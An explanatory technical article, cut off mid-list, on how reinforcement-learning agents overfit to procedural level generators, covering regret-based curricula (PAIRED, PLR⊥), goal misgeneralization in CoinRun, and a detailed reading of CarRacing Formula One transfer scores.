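# Reinforcement-learning agents that overfit to the design of their level generator

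## Level generators and what a student can learn from them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to increase the return, which is the total reward from one attempt. Most training happens in simulators and games, where the agent can make many attempts quickly.

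An agent that practises in a single maze tends to learn only that maze. Researchers therefore train agents on many fully specified variants of a task, called *levels*, such as mazes with different walls or race tracks with different bends. Nobody can draw millions of levels by hand, so a program called a *level generator* builds them from a limited set of parameters. One track generator draws a closed curve through up to twelve control points, and one maze generator scatters up to a fixed number of wall blocks. Researchers hope that an agent with enough practice on generated levels will also cope with levels that a person drew or copied from a real place. They test this by *zero-shot transfer*, which means running the trained agent on such *held-out human-designed levels* without further learning.

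An agent can do well on everything the generator produces and still fail that test. The human-designed levels may be harder or longer, or the agent may have learned something about the generator instead of the task. The platform game CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, provides a clear example of the second problem. Its generator starts the character on the far left of every level and puts a single coin, the only source of reward, on the far right. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin elsewhere after training, their agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

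### The design space

The standard mathematical description of a task in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, added one ingredient to it, a set of free parameters, and named the result an *underspecified* POMDP (UPOMDP):

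$$\mathcal{M}=(S, A, O, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma, \Theta, \mathcal{T})$$

The world can be in any of the states in $S$, the agent chooses its actions from $A$, and $O$ contains everything it might observe. The function $\mathcal{I}$ maps a state to what the agent observes, and $\mathcal{R}$ maps a state to a reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. The addition is $\Theta$, the set of possible settings of the free parameters. The transition function $\mathcal{T}: S\times A\times\Theta\to\Delta(S)$ gives the probabilities of the next state, which depend on the current state, the action and the parameter setting. In principle that setting can change at every time step, but in a maze or on a race track one setting $\theta$ usually holds for the whole attempt and specifies one level. The value of a policy $\pi$ on that level is its expected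 discounted return, $V^\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$.

The *design space* $\Theta$ is the set of all levels the generator's parameters can express. How often each level appears depends on the probability distribution that the generator or another program puts over $\Theta$. The distinction matters because choosing levels well can correct a bad distribution but can't add a level that $\Theta$ lacks.

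### How the teacher picks levels

The *teacher* is whatever chooses or builds the next level, and the *student* is the agent that trains on it. Dennis and colleagues coined the term *unsupervised environment design* (UED) for training in which the teacher adapts the levels to the student without a person choosing them.

Domain randomisation (DR) is the simplest scheme. It draws $\theta$ uniformly from $\Theta$, regardless of what the student can already do. A uniform distribution over parameters is rarely uniform over the properties a designer cares about. For example, randomly placed wall blocks seldom form a corridor. Jiang (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues more generally that randomising over a large space requires arbitrary assumptions about the distribution, and that useful levels become combinatorially rare as the space grows.

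A teacher could instead hunt for the levels on which the student scores worst. Such a teacher soon walls off the goal, and the student learns nothing. The usual fix is to choose levels by *regret*, the best achievable return on a level minus the return the student gets:

$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V^\theta(\pi')-V^\theta(\pi)$$

Regret is zero both on impossible levels and on levels the student has mastered, because no policy does better on them than the student. A *minimax regret* policy is one whose largest regret over all levels in $\Theta$ is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart, and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then a minimax regret policy also succeeds on all those levels.

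The best achievable return on a level is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it with a second student. An adversary, itself a learned policy, builds a level, which the original student (the protagonist) and the second student (the antagonist) each play several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and antagonist learn to raise this estimate, while the protagonist learns to lower it. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not, so the levels should grow harder as the protagonist improves. The protagonist plays a minimax regret policy if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own strategy,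 and the adversary and antagonist are also jointly doing the best they can. Training is not guaranteed to reach that point.

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) presented in *Prioritized Level Replay*, builds nothing. It needs only a generator that returns the same level whenever it receives the same identifier, such as a random seed. Before each attempt PLR decides at random whether to draw an unseen level or to replay an old one. After the attempt it gives the level a score, the average size of the errors in the student's own predictions of its return. The thought is that levels at the edge of the student's ability produce unstable returns and large errors, while hopeless levels produce predictable failure and small ones. PLR ranks the levels by score and replays each with a probability

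$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C,\qquad P_S\propto(1/\text{rank})^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the ranking counts. $P_C$ grows with the time since the level's last use, because an old score describes an older version of the student.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) turned PLR into robust PLR, or PLR⊥, a method with a regret guarantee. PLR⊥ replaces the prediction-error score with an estimate of regret, for example the highest return the student has achieved on the level minus the return it now predicts. It also updates the student only on *replayed* levels, and uses the student's play on fresh levels just to score them. It leaves fresh levels out of training because random levels favour policies that do well in unstructured surroundings at the expense of the worst case. If a regret-maximising teacher supplies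 a share $p$ of the training levels and a random one supplies the rest, the student at equilibrium is within $2(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$ of the best possible worst-case regret, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ bound the returns. Training only on replayed levels sets $p$ to 1, which reduces this gap to zero.

### Fixed and statistical regularities

A *fixed regularity* is a feature that holds in every level of $\Theta$, as the coin's position did in CoinRun. A policy can rely on such a regularity and play perfectly wherever it holds.

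1. On every level in $\Theta$ this policy achieves the best possible return.
2. Its average return is therefore the best possible under any distribution over $\Theta$, so DR gives the learning algorithm no reason to move away from it.
3. Its regret is zero on every level in $\Theta$, so a teacher that searches $\Theta$ for high regret has nothing to find.
4. It is thus a minimax regret policy, whatever it does on levels outside $\Theta$.

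*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", is also optimal for the true goal, such as "go to the cheese". Such levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. A fixed regularity is the case in which every level in $\Theta$ is non-distinguishing.

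The argument shows that training permits the shortcut, but the student won't necessarily learn it, because the policy the designers wanted also has zero regret. Which policy it learns depends on which is easier for the network and learning algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be the shortcut often, since shortcuts can rely on simpler features or supply more frequent reward.

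The feature may instead be a *statistical regularity*, which holds in most levels but not all. If it fails in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that relies on it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training never reaches the exact optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, the set of acceptable policies includes one that pursues the proxy. Minimizing the maximum regret does not dilute the loss, because the worst level counts in full however rare it is. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution over $\Theta$, provided that the policy observes the whole level.

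A toy example has both kinds of regularity. A coin lies in one corner of a room. The student may enter only one corner, and earns 1 if the coin is there and 0 otherwise. The generator draws a random whole number from 1 to 50. If the number is 1, it puts the coin at the bottom right; otherwise, it puts the coin at the top right. The coin is always on the right, which is a fixed regularity, and it is at the top in 98% of draws, which is a statistical one.

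| Policy | Average return, random draws | Highest regret in Θ | Average return if half the levels have the coin at the bottom right | Average return on human-made levels, all four corners equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always enter the top right corner | 0.98 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Go right, then match the coin's height | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Go to the coin | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

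Under DR, the top-right habit has an average regret of 0.02, which may be too small for imperfect training to correct. A regret-based teacher finds the bottom-right levels and plays them more often, which raises the habit's average regret. But no mixture of the generator's levels separates "go right, then match the height" from "go to the coin". Only the levels in the last column do, and the generator cannot make them.

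Training can even favor the wrong policy instead of leaving a tie. Suppose the student must spend a step to see the left half of the room, and the discount factor is 0.95. A policy that always looks left first then earns 0.95 on every generated level, while one that goes straight to the right earns 1.00. Looking left has a regret of 0.05, so both reward and regret push the student away from the only habit that would find coins on the left. This case is probably more realistic than a tie in a maze that the student sees through a small window.

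### What happens when the regularity breaks

In CoinRun, modest variation in where the coin appeared was enough to change what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's habit of running past it. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere. The training levels did not force it to learn this, since every coin still lay on the right. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues confined the cheese to a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

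Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied $\alpha$ directly in three small grid worlds, from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. In a maze where the cheese usually sits in the corner, DR kept producing corner-seeking agents until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods they tried avoided this at 1%, and some did at lower percentages. In a world of keys and chests, though, DR beat one of the regret-based methods, ACCEL, which works like PLR⊥ but also makes small random edits to the levels it has stored. This happened because the practical estimator of regret uses the best return the student has achieved so far on a level, and the student rarely achieved a high return by luck on the levels that mattered. Similarly, if the student in the toy room never stumbles into the bottom right corner, its best return there stays at 0, and so does its estimated regret. Choosing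 levels by regret can therefore correct a statistical regularity, but an algorithm that has to estimate regret may fail to do so.

At $\alpha=0$ the regret-based methods failed as the argument implies, except that ACCEL prevented the failure when its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese. The starting generator never produced such levels, but the editor could, so the regularity was not fixed across all the levels the teacher could produce. PLR⊥ can replay only levels the generator has already drawn, so a sufficiently rare feature is effectively absent for it.

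### Why fresh levels do not expose a fixed regularity

Researchers more often worry about a different kind of overfitting, in which the agent memorises the particular levels it trained on. The blog post *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes this in a small maze, where the agent recognises a training level from its first observation and then follows a route that works only on that level. The route fails on a new level with the same first observation. According to the post, a collection of such level-specific routes has zero regret on a finite training set, so minimax regret over that set does not protect against memorising.

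The standard measure of memorising is the *generalisation gap*, the return on training levels minus the return on unseen levels from the same generator. The gap shrinks as the number of training levels grows. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues (2018) saw substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and a noticeable amount even at 16,000. They also trained agents on a new level in every episode, about two million in all, so that the agents could not memorise a subset. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap across the sixteen games of the Procgen benchmark.

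The coin was at the far right of all two million levels, and the generator would put it there in any further levels too. A policy that relies on a fixed regularity like this plays unseen levels from the same generator exactly as well as it plays the training levels, so its generalisation gap is zero. More levels from that generator would neither remove the reliance nor reveal it. Only a test on levels from a different source can reveal it.

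Even then, the score can overstate or understate what an agent has learned. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek the coin out and would run right past it, and its small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. A skilled agent can also score low if it pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore count agents that die or get stuck, which have failed in skill, separately from those that travel skilfully to the wrong place. A drop in return on human-designed levels does not by itself distinguish the two.

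Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, who developed UED, write that their methods cannot be expected to produce robust zero-shot transfer if the levels defined by the free parameters do not sufficiently align with the target domain, and that choosing those parameters well can be very difficult. The hopes for real-world deployment in Jiang's thesis likewise depend on a "sufficiently expressive design space". The 2021 paper observes that the difficulty extends beyond UED, because every simulator leaves something out, and that a UPOMDP at least requires its designer to write down what may vary.

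## Race tracks from twelve control points, tested on Formula One circuits

When Jiang and colleagues adapted the driving game CarRacing for UED in 2021, they varied only the shape of the road between levels. Their generator draws each road from at most twelve control points. After training, they tested the students on copies of twenty Formula One circuits. People designed these circuits to challenge professional drivers, and the generator cannot draw them. Its design space is simple enough that a reader can list most of what its tracks have in common before looking at the scores.

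### The car and its reward

The student receives a colour picture of 96×96 pixels. The top 84 rows show the car and the nearby road from above, in a view that moves and turns with the car. The bottom 12 rows show a dashboard. Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, the documentation of the game's current version, lists the dashboard's instruments as speed, four brake sensors, steering wheel position and a gyroscope. The student outputs three numbers: steering, from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and gas and brake, each from 0 to 1. Its neural network has no memory of earlier pictures, so any information about the bend it has just left must come from the current picture.

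The road consists of $L$ short polygons laid end to end. The car earns $1000/L$ points the first time it drives over each polygon and loses 0.1 points at every time step. A full lap therefore earns 1,000 points on a track of any length, minus the points lost to time. In Gymnasium's worked example, a car that finishes in 732 steps gets 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8 points. The standard game also deducts 100 points from a car that leaves the playing field. Jiang and colleagues dropped this penalty, but they end the attempt if the car strays too far from the track.

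The student also repeats each action for eight time steps before choosing again, so its 5 million training actions amount to 40 million steps of simulated driving.

### How the generator draws a track

A track comes about in four steps.

1. The generator places 12 control points within a fixed distance of the centre of a square playing field. DR and the PLR methods draw the points at random. The learned adversary in PAIRED picks them one at a time from a 10×10 grid and cannot pick the same cell twice. The game then scales the grid up to the size of the field. The spacing of the cells keeps points from crowding together, which would make the road overlap itself too much.
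2. The points define a closed Bézier curve, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a short list of points. Preset limits on curvature rule out the most extreme bends.
3. The game puts the car on the road polygon closest to an angle of 0°, as measured from the centre of the field, and points it counterclockwise.
4. The attempt ends when the car has finished the lap or after 1,000 time steps.

There are about $10^{15}$ ways to pick 12 cells out of 100, so the generator won't run out of tracks. A DR student, which gets a new random track for each attempt, drives on at least 40,000 of them in 40 million steps.

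The original CarRacing generator also used twelve points, but more restrictively. It places one checkpoint in each of twelve 30° slices around the centre and runs the road past them in order of angle. The road can swing in and out, but it mostly keeps going round the centre. Tang's *car racing*, a version of the original code with altered colours and backgrounds, keeps this track builder. Jiang and colleagues switched to Bézier curves to get more varied tracks.

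### What every generated track has in common

Several features follow from these rules, whichever teacher picks the track:

- The road is a closed loop whose whole shape depends on no more than twelve points.
- Its bends stay within the same curvature limits.
- The car starts at the same bearing from the centre and sets off counterclockwise.
- The student has at most 1,000 time steps, or 125 actions, to get round.
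- If the road does not cross itself, one lap contains exactly 360° more turning to the left than to the right.

The 360° follows from the fact that the car ends a lap facing the way it started. Let $\varphi$ be the direction of the road and $s$ the distance along it. The curvature $\kappa=d\varphi/ds$ is positive in left-hand bends and negative in right-hand ones. Over a lap the direction must change by a whole number $k$ of full turns:

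$$\oint \kappa\,ds = 360^\circ\times k$$

On a circle driven counterclockwise, $k=1$. Any smooth loop that does not cross itself can be bent gradually into a circle without ever crossing itself on the way. The total turning changes gradually during the bending, but $k$ can only be a whole number, so it cannot change at all. It must have been 1 from the start. If $A_{\text{left}}$ and $A_{\text{right}}$ are the total angles of left and right turning in a lap, then

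$$A_{\text{left}}-A_{\text{right}}=360^\circ,\qquad \frac{A_{\text{left}}}{A_{\text{left}}+A_{\text{right}}}=\frac12+\frac{180^\circ}{A_{\text{left}}+A_{\text{right}}}$$

An oval has 360° of turning, all of it to the left. Each extra wiggle adds equal amounts of left and right turning, so the left surplus stays at 360° but becomes a smaller share of the total. A track with 1,080° of turning has 720° to the left and 360° to the right, so two thirds of its turning is to the left. At 2,000°, the left share falls to 59%.

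Even with the surplus of left turns, a student has to learn to turn right, because most tracks with any complexity have right-hand bends and a car that goes straight on at the first one loses most of the points. The student could still learn weaker habits, such as drifting left when the road goes out of view. The area inside the loop is also always on the driver's left. The compass direction at the start is probably useless to the student, because the picture turns with the car.

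The derivation works only if the road does not cross itself, and Jiang and colleagues give no rule that excludes every crossing. They write only that the grid prevents *excessive* overlap. On a figure of eight, the left and right turns cancel out. If the generator never makes such tracks, the surplus holds on every track. Otherwise, it is only a statistical tendency.

The rarity of sharp corners is a clearer case of a statistical regularity. Twelve random points usually give a fairly gentle road, and Jiang and colleagues describe the DR tracks as having "average complexity, with few sharp turns". Hairpins and places where the student sees two stretches of road side by side do occur, but too rarely to affect a DR student's average return much.

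### Twenty real circuits

The test set, CarRacing-F1, contains twenty circuits, including Monza, Spa-Francorchamps, Silverstone and Monaco. Most are from recent Formula One seasons, with a few historical favourites such as the Nürburgring. The simulated circuits keep the game's car, reward and picture. Training episodes allow 1,000 steps, but the student gets up to 1,500 on six of the test circuits, 2,000 on ten, and 2,500 on four (Bahrain, China, Malaysia and Portugal).

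Jiang and colleagues call the circuits strictly out of distribution because a Bézier curve with 12 control points cannot represent them. A real circuit has too many separate bends. The copy of the Singapore street circuit, for example, has more than 20 control points, according to *Generalization through Diversity* (2023), a study that trained students for the same test. The teachers therefore cannot give the student that circuit to practise on.

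This claim concerns whole laps, but the student sees only a small piece of road at a time, and many pieces of a real circuit may look much like pieces of a generated one. Jiang and colleagues attribute DR's moderate success partly to the occasional hairpins on random tracks. They do not measure how far each circuit lies outside the design space. A circuit with few corners, such as the Red Bull Ring in Austria, may be close to a track drawn from twelve points.

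They left out the Japanese and Canadian rounds because the tracks at Suzuka and the Circuit Gilles Villeneuve overlap. Suzuka is a figure of eight with a bridge, which a flat game cannot reproduce. The omission makes practical sense, but it removes an informative case from the benchmark. Suzuka's left and right turns add up to the same angle, whereas a circuit that does not cross itself always turns 360° more in one direction than in the other.

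Whether the copied Formula One circuits have a surplus of left or right turns depends on which way the cars drive them. Most real Formula One races run clockwise, which gives a surplus of right turns. Jiang and colleagues specify that cars start counterclockwise on the generated tracks, but they do not give a driving direction for the circuits. If the cars drive the circuits counterclockwise too, the benchmark has a surplus of left turns, as the training tracks do, and cannot show whether students rely on it.

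### The scores

Jiang and colleagues trained ten students with each of five methods and tested each student ten times on each circuit. The methods were DR, PAIRED, PLR, PLR⊥ and REPAIRED, which combines PAIRED's learned adversary with replay. In REPAIRED, the adversary builds the tracks, and the students train only on stored tracks with high estimated regret. All the students had the same network, learning algorithm and amount of driving.

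For comparison, Jiang and colleagues tested AttentionAgent, which Tang, Nguyen and Ha had published in 2020 and which had the best CarRacing results at the time. It uses self-attention to pick out the most relevant patches of the picture, and its developers trained it by evolving a population of 256 agents over 8.2 billion steps. Repeating that training would have taken too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues ran the single set of weights that the developers had released.

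| Method | Mean return, 20 circuits (± standard error) | China | USA | Monaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 341 ± 22 | 115 | 263 | 268 |
| PAIRED | 19 ± 15 | −101 | −119 | −28 |
| REPAIRED | 293 ± 18 | 7 | 120 | 256 |
| PLR | 408 ± 12 | 84 | 243 | 360 |
| PLR⊥ | 534 ± 7 | 228 | 381 | 486 |
| AttentionAgent (one run) | 477 | 344 | −192 | 835 |

PLR⊥ has the highest mean of the five training methods on every circuit, although it leads PLR by only one point on the Dutch circuit (419 to 418). Its lead over each of the other methods across the whole benchmark is statistically significant (p < 0.001). PAIRED fails for a separate reason, an adversary that drifts towards easy tracks, and REPAIRED only partly fixes the problem.

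Scores depend about as much on the circuit as on the method. The PLR⊥ students average 712 on the Mexican circuit and 228 on the Chinese circuit in Shanghai, a difference of 484 points. The best and worst methods differ by 515 points over the whole benchmark. Shanghai is the hardest circuit for DR, REPAIRED, PLR and PLR⊥.

AttentionAgent does not fit this ordering. It beats the PLR⊥ students on ten of the twenty circuits, including Shanghai. It gets close to a perfect score in Monaco but scores −192 on the Circuit of the Americas. PLR⊥ has a higher mean because it avoids very low scores. The AttentionAgent results come from one run, so we can't tell whether a second agent would fail on the same circuits.

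Jiang and colleagues attribute the PLR⊥ students' advantage over AttentionAgent purely to the choice of training tracks, but the comparison can't establish this because AttentionAgent also used a different network, learning method and track generator. The comparison does show that good scores on these circuits don't require billions of steps, since the PLR⊥ students updated their policies on about 20 million, less than 0.25% of AttentionAgent's total.

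Jiang and colleagues chose the settings of their learning algorithms, such as the learning rate and the size of the store of tracks, by the average return on the copies of Monza, Singapore and the Nürburgring. These three are also among the twenty test circuits, so they were not fully held out. The effect seems small, since the per-circuit scores on the other 17 average about 340 for DR and 525 for PLR⊥, nearly the same as on all twenty.

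### From points to distance

A return of 341 is hard to picture. If a car covers a share $f$ of the road's polygons in $n$ time steps, its return is

$$R = 1000f-0.1n$$

Jiang and colleagues report $R$ but not $n$. The limit $N$ on the number of steps still confines $f$ to a range:

$$\frac{R}{1000}\;\le\; f\;\le\;\frac{R+0.1N}{1000}$$

This holds only if the time penalty is 0.1 per simulated step, which is worth checking because actions are repeated. The code that Tang adapted subtracts the 0.1 inside the function that advances the simulation by one step. If a wrapper calls that function eight times for each action, the penalty is 0.8 per action. The time limit must also count simulated steps, because if it counted actions, a student could lose eight times as much before its time ran out.

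Two figures from Jiang and colleagues fit this reading. Their learning algorithm collects experience in stretches of 125 actions, which at eight steps each fill the 1,000 steps of a training attempt. The PAIRED students also average −119 on the American circuit, where only 250 actions fit into the 2,000 steps, so a charge of 0.1 per action could not take away more than 25 points. Repeating actions therefore doesn't change the total charge, which is at most 150, 200 or 250 points, depending on the circuit. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, also notes that the range of possible returns varies between circuits because their step limits differ.

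The limit averages 1,950 steps over the twenty circuits, so the range for the mean is 19.5 percentage points wide.

| Method | Share of road covered, 20 circuits | China | USA | Monaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 34–54% | 12–37% | 26–46% | 27–42% |
| PAIRED | 2–21% | 0–15% | 0–8% | 0–12% |
| REPAIRED | 29–49% | 1–26% | 12–32% | 26–41% |
| PLR | 41–60% | 8–33% | 24–44% | 36–51% |
| PLR⊥ | 53–73% | 23–48% | 38–58% | 49–64% |
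| AttentionAgent (one run) | 48–67% | 34–59% | 0–1% | 84–99% |

The upper end is right if every attempt ran to the time limit. The true figure is always somewhat above the lower end, because the lower end would require attempts that took no time. Attempts that ended early because the car strayed too far bring the figure closer to the lower end. Very different kinds of driving can also produce the same average. A student that covers half the road on average may stop halfway on every attempt, or it may finish half its attempts and crash at the first corner on the rest.

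The scores do show that no method completed all its laps on any of the twenty circuits. Under the formula, a car that finishes the lap within the limit gets at least 850 points on a 1,500-step circuit, 800 on a 2,000-step circuit and 750 on a 2,500-step circuit. Every average in the results is below the minimum for its circuit, even AttentionAgent's 835 in Monaco, where the minimum is 850.

It also helps explain the return of −192 in Texas. To score that low, the car must have used at least 1,920 of its 2,000 steps on average while covering less than 1% of the road. It apparently got stuck or wandered near the start until time ran out; it did not crash out of the race.

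### Why hard random tracks help

Jiang and colleagues attribute the success of PLR⊥ to the tracks it replays. The random generator occasionally produces a demanding track, with hairpins and quick changes of direction. In this experiment PLR⊥ stores up to 8,000 high-scoring tracks, and about half of all attempts are replays of these. Jiang and colleagues say the method ends up with the most challenging of the random tracks, which look more like circuits designed by people.

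The score they use in CarRacing does not measure difficulty directly. It is the *positive value loss*:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big),\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$$

Here $V$ is the return that the student predicts from its current state, and $\delta_k$ is the amount by which action $k$ turned out better than predicted. The inner sum adds up these differences from time $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per action. The outer sum averages the results over the attempt, ignoring the negative ones. In CarRacing, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$, so the weight halves about every six actions. A track scores high if it has stretches where the student does better than it predicted. Hard tracks have more of these than easy ones, because the student predicts its return more accurately on an easy road.

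In this experiment, PLR and PLR⊥ use the same score, store size and replay rate, and Jiang and colleagues describe the tracks the two methods select as similarly complex. But PLR also learns from fresh random tracks, which make up about half of its training. PLR⊥ leaves them out and scores 126 points higher with half as many updates. Training on the random tracks therefore seems to hurt the student's performance, presumably because they reward it for driving well on gentle roads.

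That agrees with the theory of PLR⊥. When a random teacher supplies half of the training levels, the bound on the student's worst-case regret is as wide as the whole range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. A student trained only on high-regret tracks should do better in its worst cases. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took the lowest return from each student's ten attempts at a circuit. These minimum returns were higher on average for PLR⊥ than for the other methods on many circuits, including the difficult Russian and American ones. However, the theory covers tracks in the design space and does not guarantee anything about Formula One circuits.

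The evidence that the selected tracks resemble real circuits is weaker, consisting of pictures of sample tracks from each method next to a picture of the Nürburgring. For their mazes, Jiang and colleagues counted walls and measured path lengths throughout training, but they give no comparable figures for the tracks, such as the number of hairpins or the total turning per lap. The resemblance looks plausible, but without such figures it is hard to tell whether it helps the agents or whether, more simply, training on harder tracks improves driving on any track.

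PLR⊥ scores 193 points higher than DR on the real circuits, using only tracks that DR could also have drawn. On either account, at least that much of DR's shortfall therefore came from how often the generator produces each kind of track, not from what it can't produce. If the selected tracks do have more bends, their left and right turning is also closer to balanced, because the surplus of 360° is a smaller share of the total. But the car still sets off counterclockwise on every track, and no lap has more bends than twelve points allow.

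## What the Formula One results show about overfitting

DR students average 341 points on the copied Formula One circuits, where even a slow complete lap would earn at least 750. They may have learned the peculiarities of a twelve-point track generator instead of learning to drive. This explanation requires that they drive clearly better on fresh generated tracks than on the circuits. It also requires that the difference come from their reliance on some regularity in the generated tracks, and not from the circuits being harder for any driver.

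Jiang and colleagues give no average return for fresh generated tracks, so the size of the drop on the Formula One circuits is unknown. A low score on the circuits is not by itself evidence of overfitting to the generator. PAIRED's students average 19 points there, but by the end of training they could not drive the original game's simpler tracks either, so their low score reflects poor driving in general.

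### Longer laps

A training attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues write that the circuits need 1,500 or 2,000, but their table lists 2,500 for four of them, and Jiang's thesis repeats the inconsistency. If the table is wrong, a student can lose at most 200 points for time on those four circuits, instead of 250.

A longer lap lowers the return even of a student that drives just as well as before. Suppose that fatal mistakes happen at random, on average once every distance $d$, and that a lap has length $\ell$. The average share of the lap that the car covers is then

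$$f=\frac{1-e^{-x}}{x},\qquad x=\frac{\ell}{d}$$

DR students cover between 34% and 54% of the road on the circuits. The middle of that range, 44%, corresponds to $x\approx1.95$. On laps half as long, with equally difficult bends, the same students would cover 64%. PLR⊥ students would improve from 63% to 79%. If the circuits are about twice as long as the training tracks, as the step limits suggest, length alone could lower coverage by 16 to 20 percentage points. The model is crude, because real cars fail at particular corners, but it produces a sizeable drop without any overfitting.

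Averaging the published scores by step limit shows the expected trend:

| Step limit | Circuits | DR | PLR | PLR⊥ | Lead of PLR⊥ over DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 6 | 389 | 457 | 590 | 202 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 354 | 414 | 538 | 184 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 243 | 296 | 425 | 182 |

Between the first and last rows, DR loses 145 points and PLR⊥ loses 165. The time penalty could account for up to 100 of those points, since a car that never finishes incurs it for another 1,000 steps. But length explains only part of the variation. The PLR⊥ students do best in Mexico (712) and Hungary (708), which allow 2,000 steps, and much worse in Monaco (486) and Belgium (474), which allow 1,500. Shanghai also lowers the averages in the last row. On the other three circuits, PLR⊥ averages 491 and DR 286.

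### Sharp bends and neighbouring stretches of road

Hairpins and neighbouring stretches of road are rare on the random tracks but more common on the circuits. Hairpins are difficult for any driver. Neighbouring stretches are difficult because the student has no memory, so if the car slides off and rejoins the wrong one, or turns round, the student may not be able to tell from the picture. If it then drives back the way it came, it earns no reward for a long time and keeps incurring the time penalty.

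Students meet both so seldom in training that it is hard to tell whether they fail because of difficulty or overfitting. One student may never have learned to take a hairpin because it met so few, while another may have learned a rule that only works on gentle roads, such as never braking hard. Both students could leave the road at the same corner and get the same return. More practice on hairpins, which the generator can produce, should help both students.

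The generator cannot produce a bend tighter than its curvature limits allow. Checking whether the twenty circuits contain such bends would require no training. One could measure the radius of every bend on the circuits and on a few thousand random tracks, then count how many real bends fall outside the generated range. Jiang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Too little practice

AttentionAgent provides the best evidence that an agent trained on a narrow generator can drive well on real circuits. It learned to drive on the original game's twelve-point roads, which always run in the same direction round the centre and vary less than the Bézier tracks. It still scored above 700 on seven of the twenty circuits, so it covered at least 73% of the road on each.

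It also had over 200 times as much practice as the students in the 2021 comparison, which may be one reason for its higher scores. Training the DR students for longer would help to show whether they were undertrained or overfitting. If their returns kept rising on both fresh generated tracks and the circuits, the original students were undertrained. If their returns rose on generated tracks but fell on the circuits, they would be overfitting to the generator. Memorised tracks could not explain that difference, because every training track is new.

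### Settings chosen on three of the circuits

Jiang and colleagues tuned their settings on the Italian, Singapore and German circuits, using three students for each combination of settings. They first chose the learning algorithm's settings by training DR students for 300 updates each. They then searched over five more settings for PLR, including the share of replayed tracks, and reused the best ones for PLR⊥ and REPAIRED. DR has no such settings, so there were more chances to fit the replay methods to the three circuits.

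The three circuits have little effect on the comparison. PLR⊥ leads DR by 206 points on those three and by 186 on the other seventeen. Without the three, AttentionAgent averages about 486, PLR 395, REPAIRED 293 and PAIRED 27. The averages for DR and PLR⊥ hardly change, and the ranking is the same as on all twenty circuits.

The tuning favours settings under which students transfer well to real circuits, and so works against settings under which they overfit to the generator's peculiarities. A team that tuned only on fresh generated tracks, because it had no real circuits, might see a larger drop in performance on real ones.

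### Later scores on the same circuits

In *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, Teoh, Li and Varakantham tested CENIE (Coverage-based Evaluation of Novelty In Environment), an approach in which the teacher selects tracks for unfamiliar experiences as well as high regret. A track counts as novel if it leads the student to situations or actions that were rare in its recent training. The novelty score does not directly use the track's shape.

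1. CENIE keeps a store of the student's recent states and actions and drops the oldest entries as new ones arrive.
2. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to the store. This is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions that gives high probability to common experiences and low probability to rare ones.
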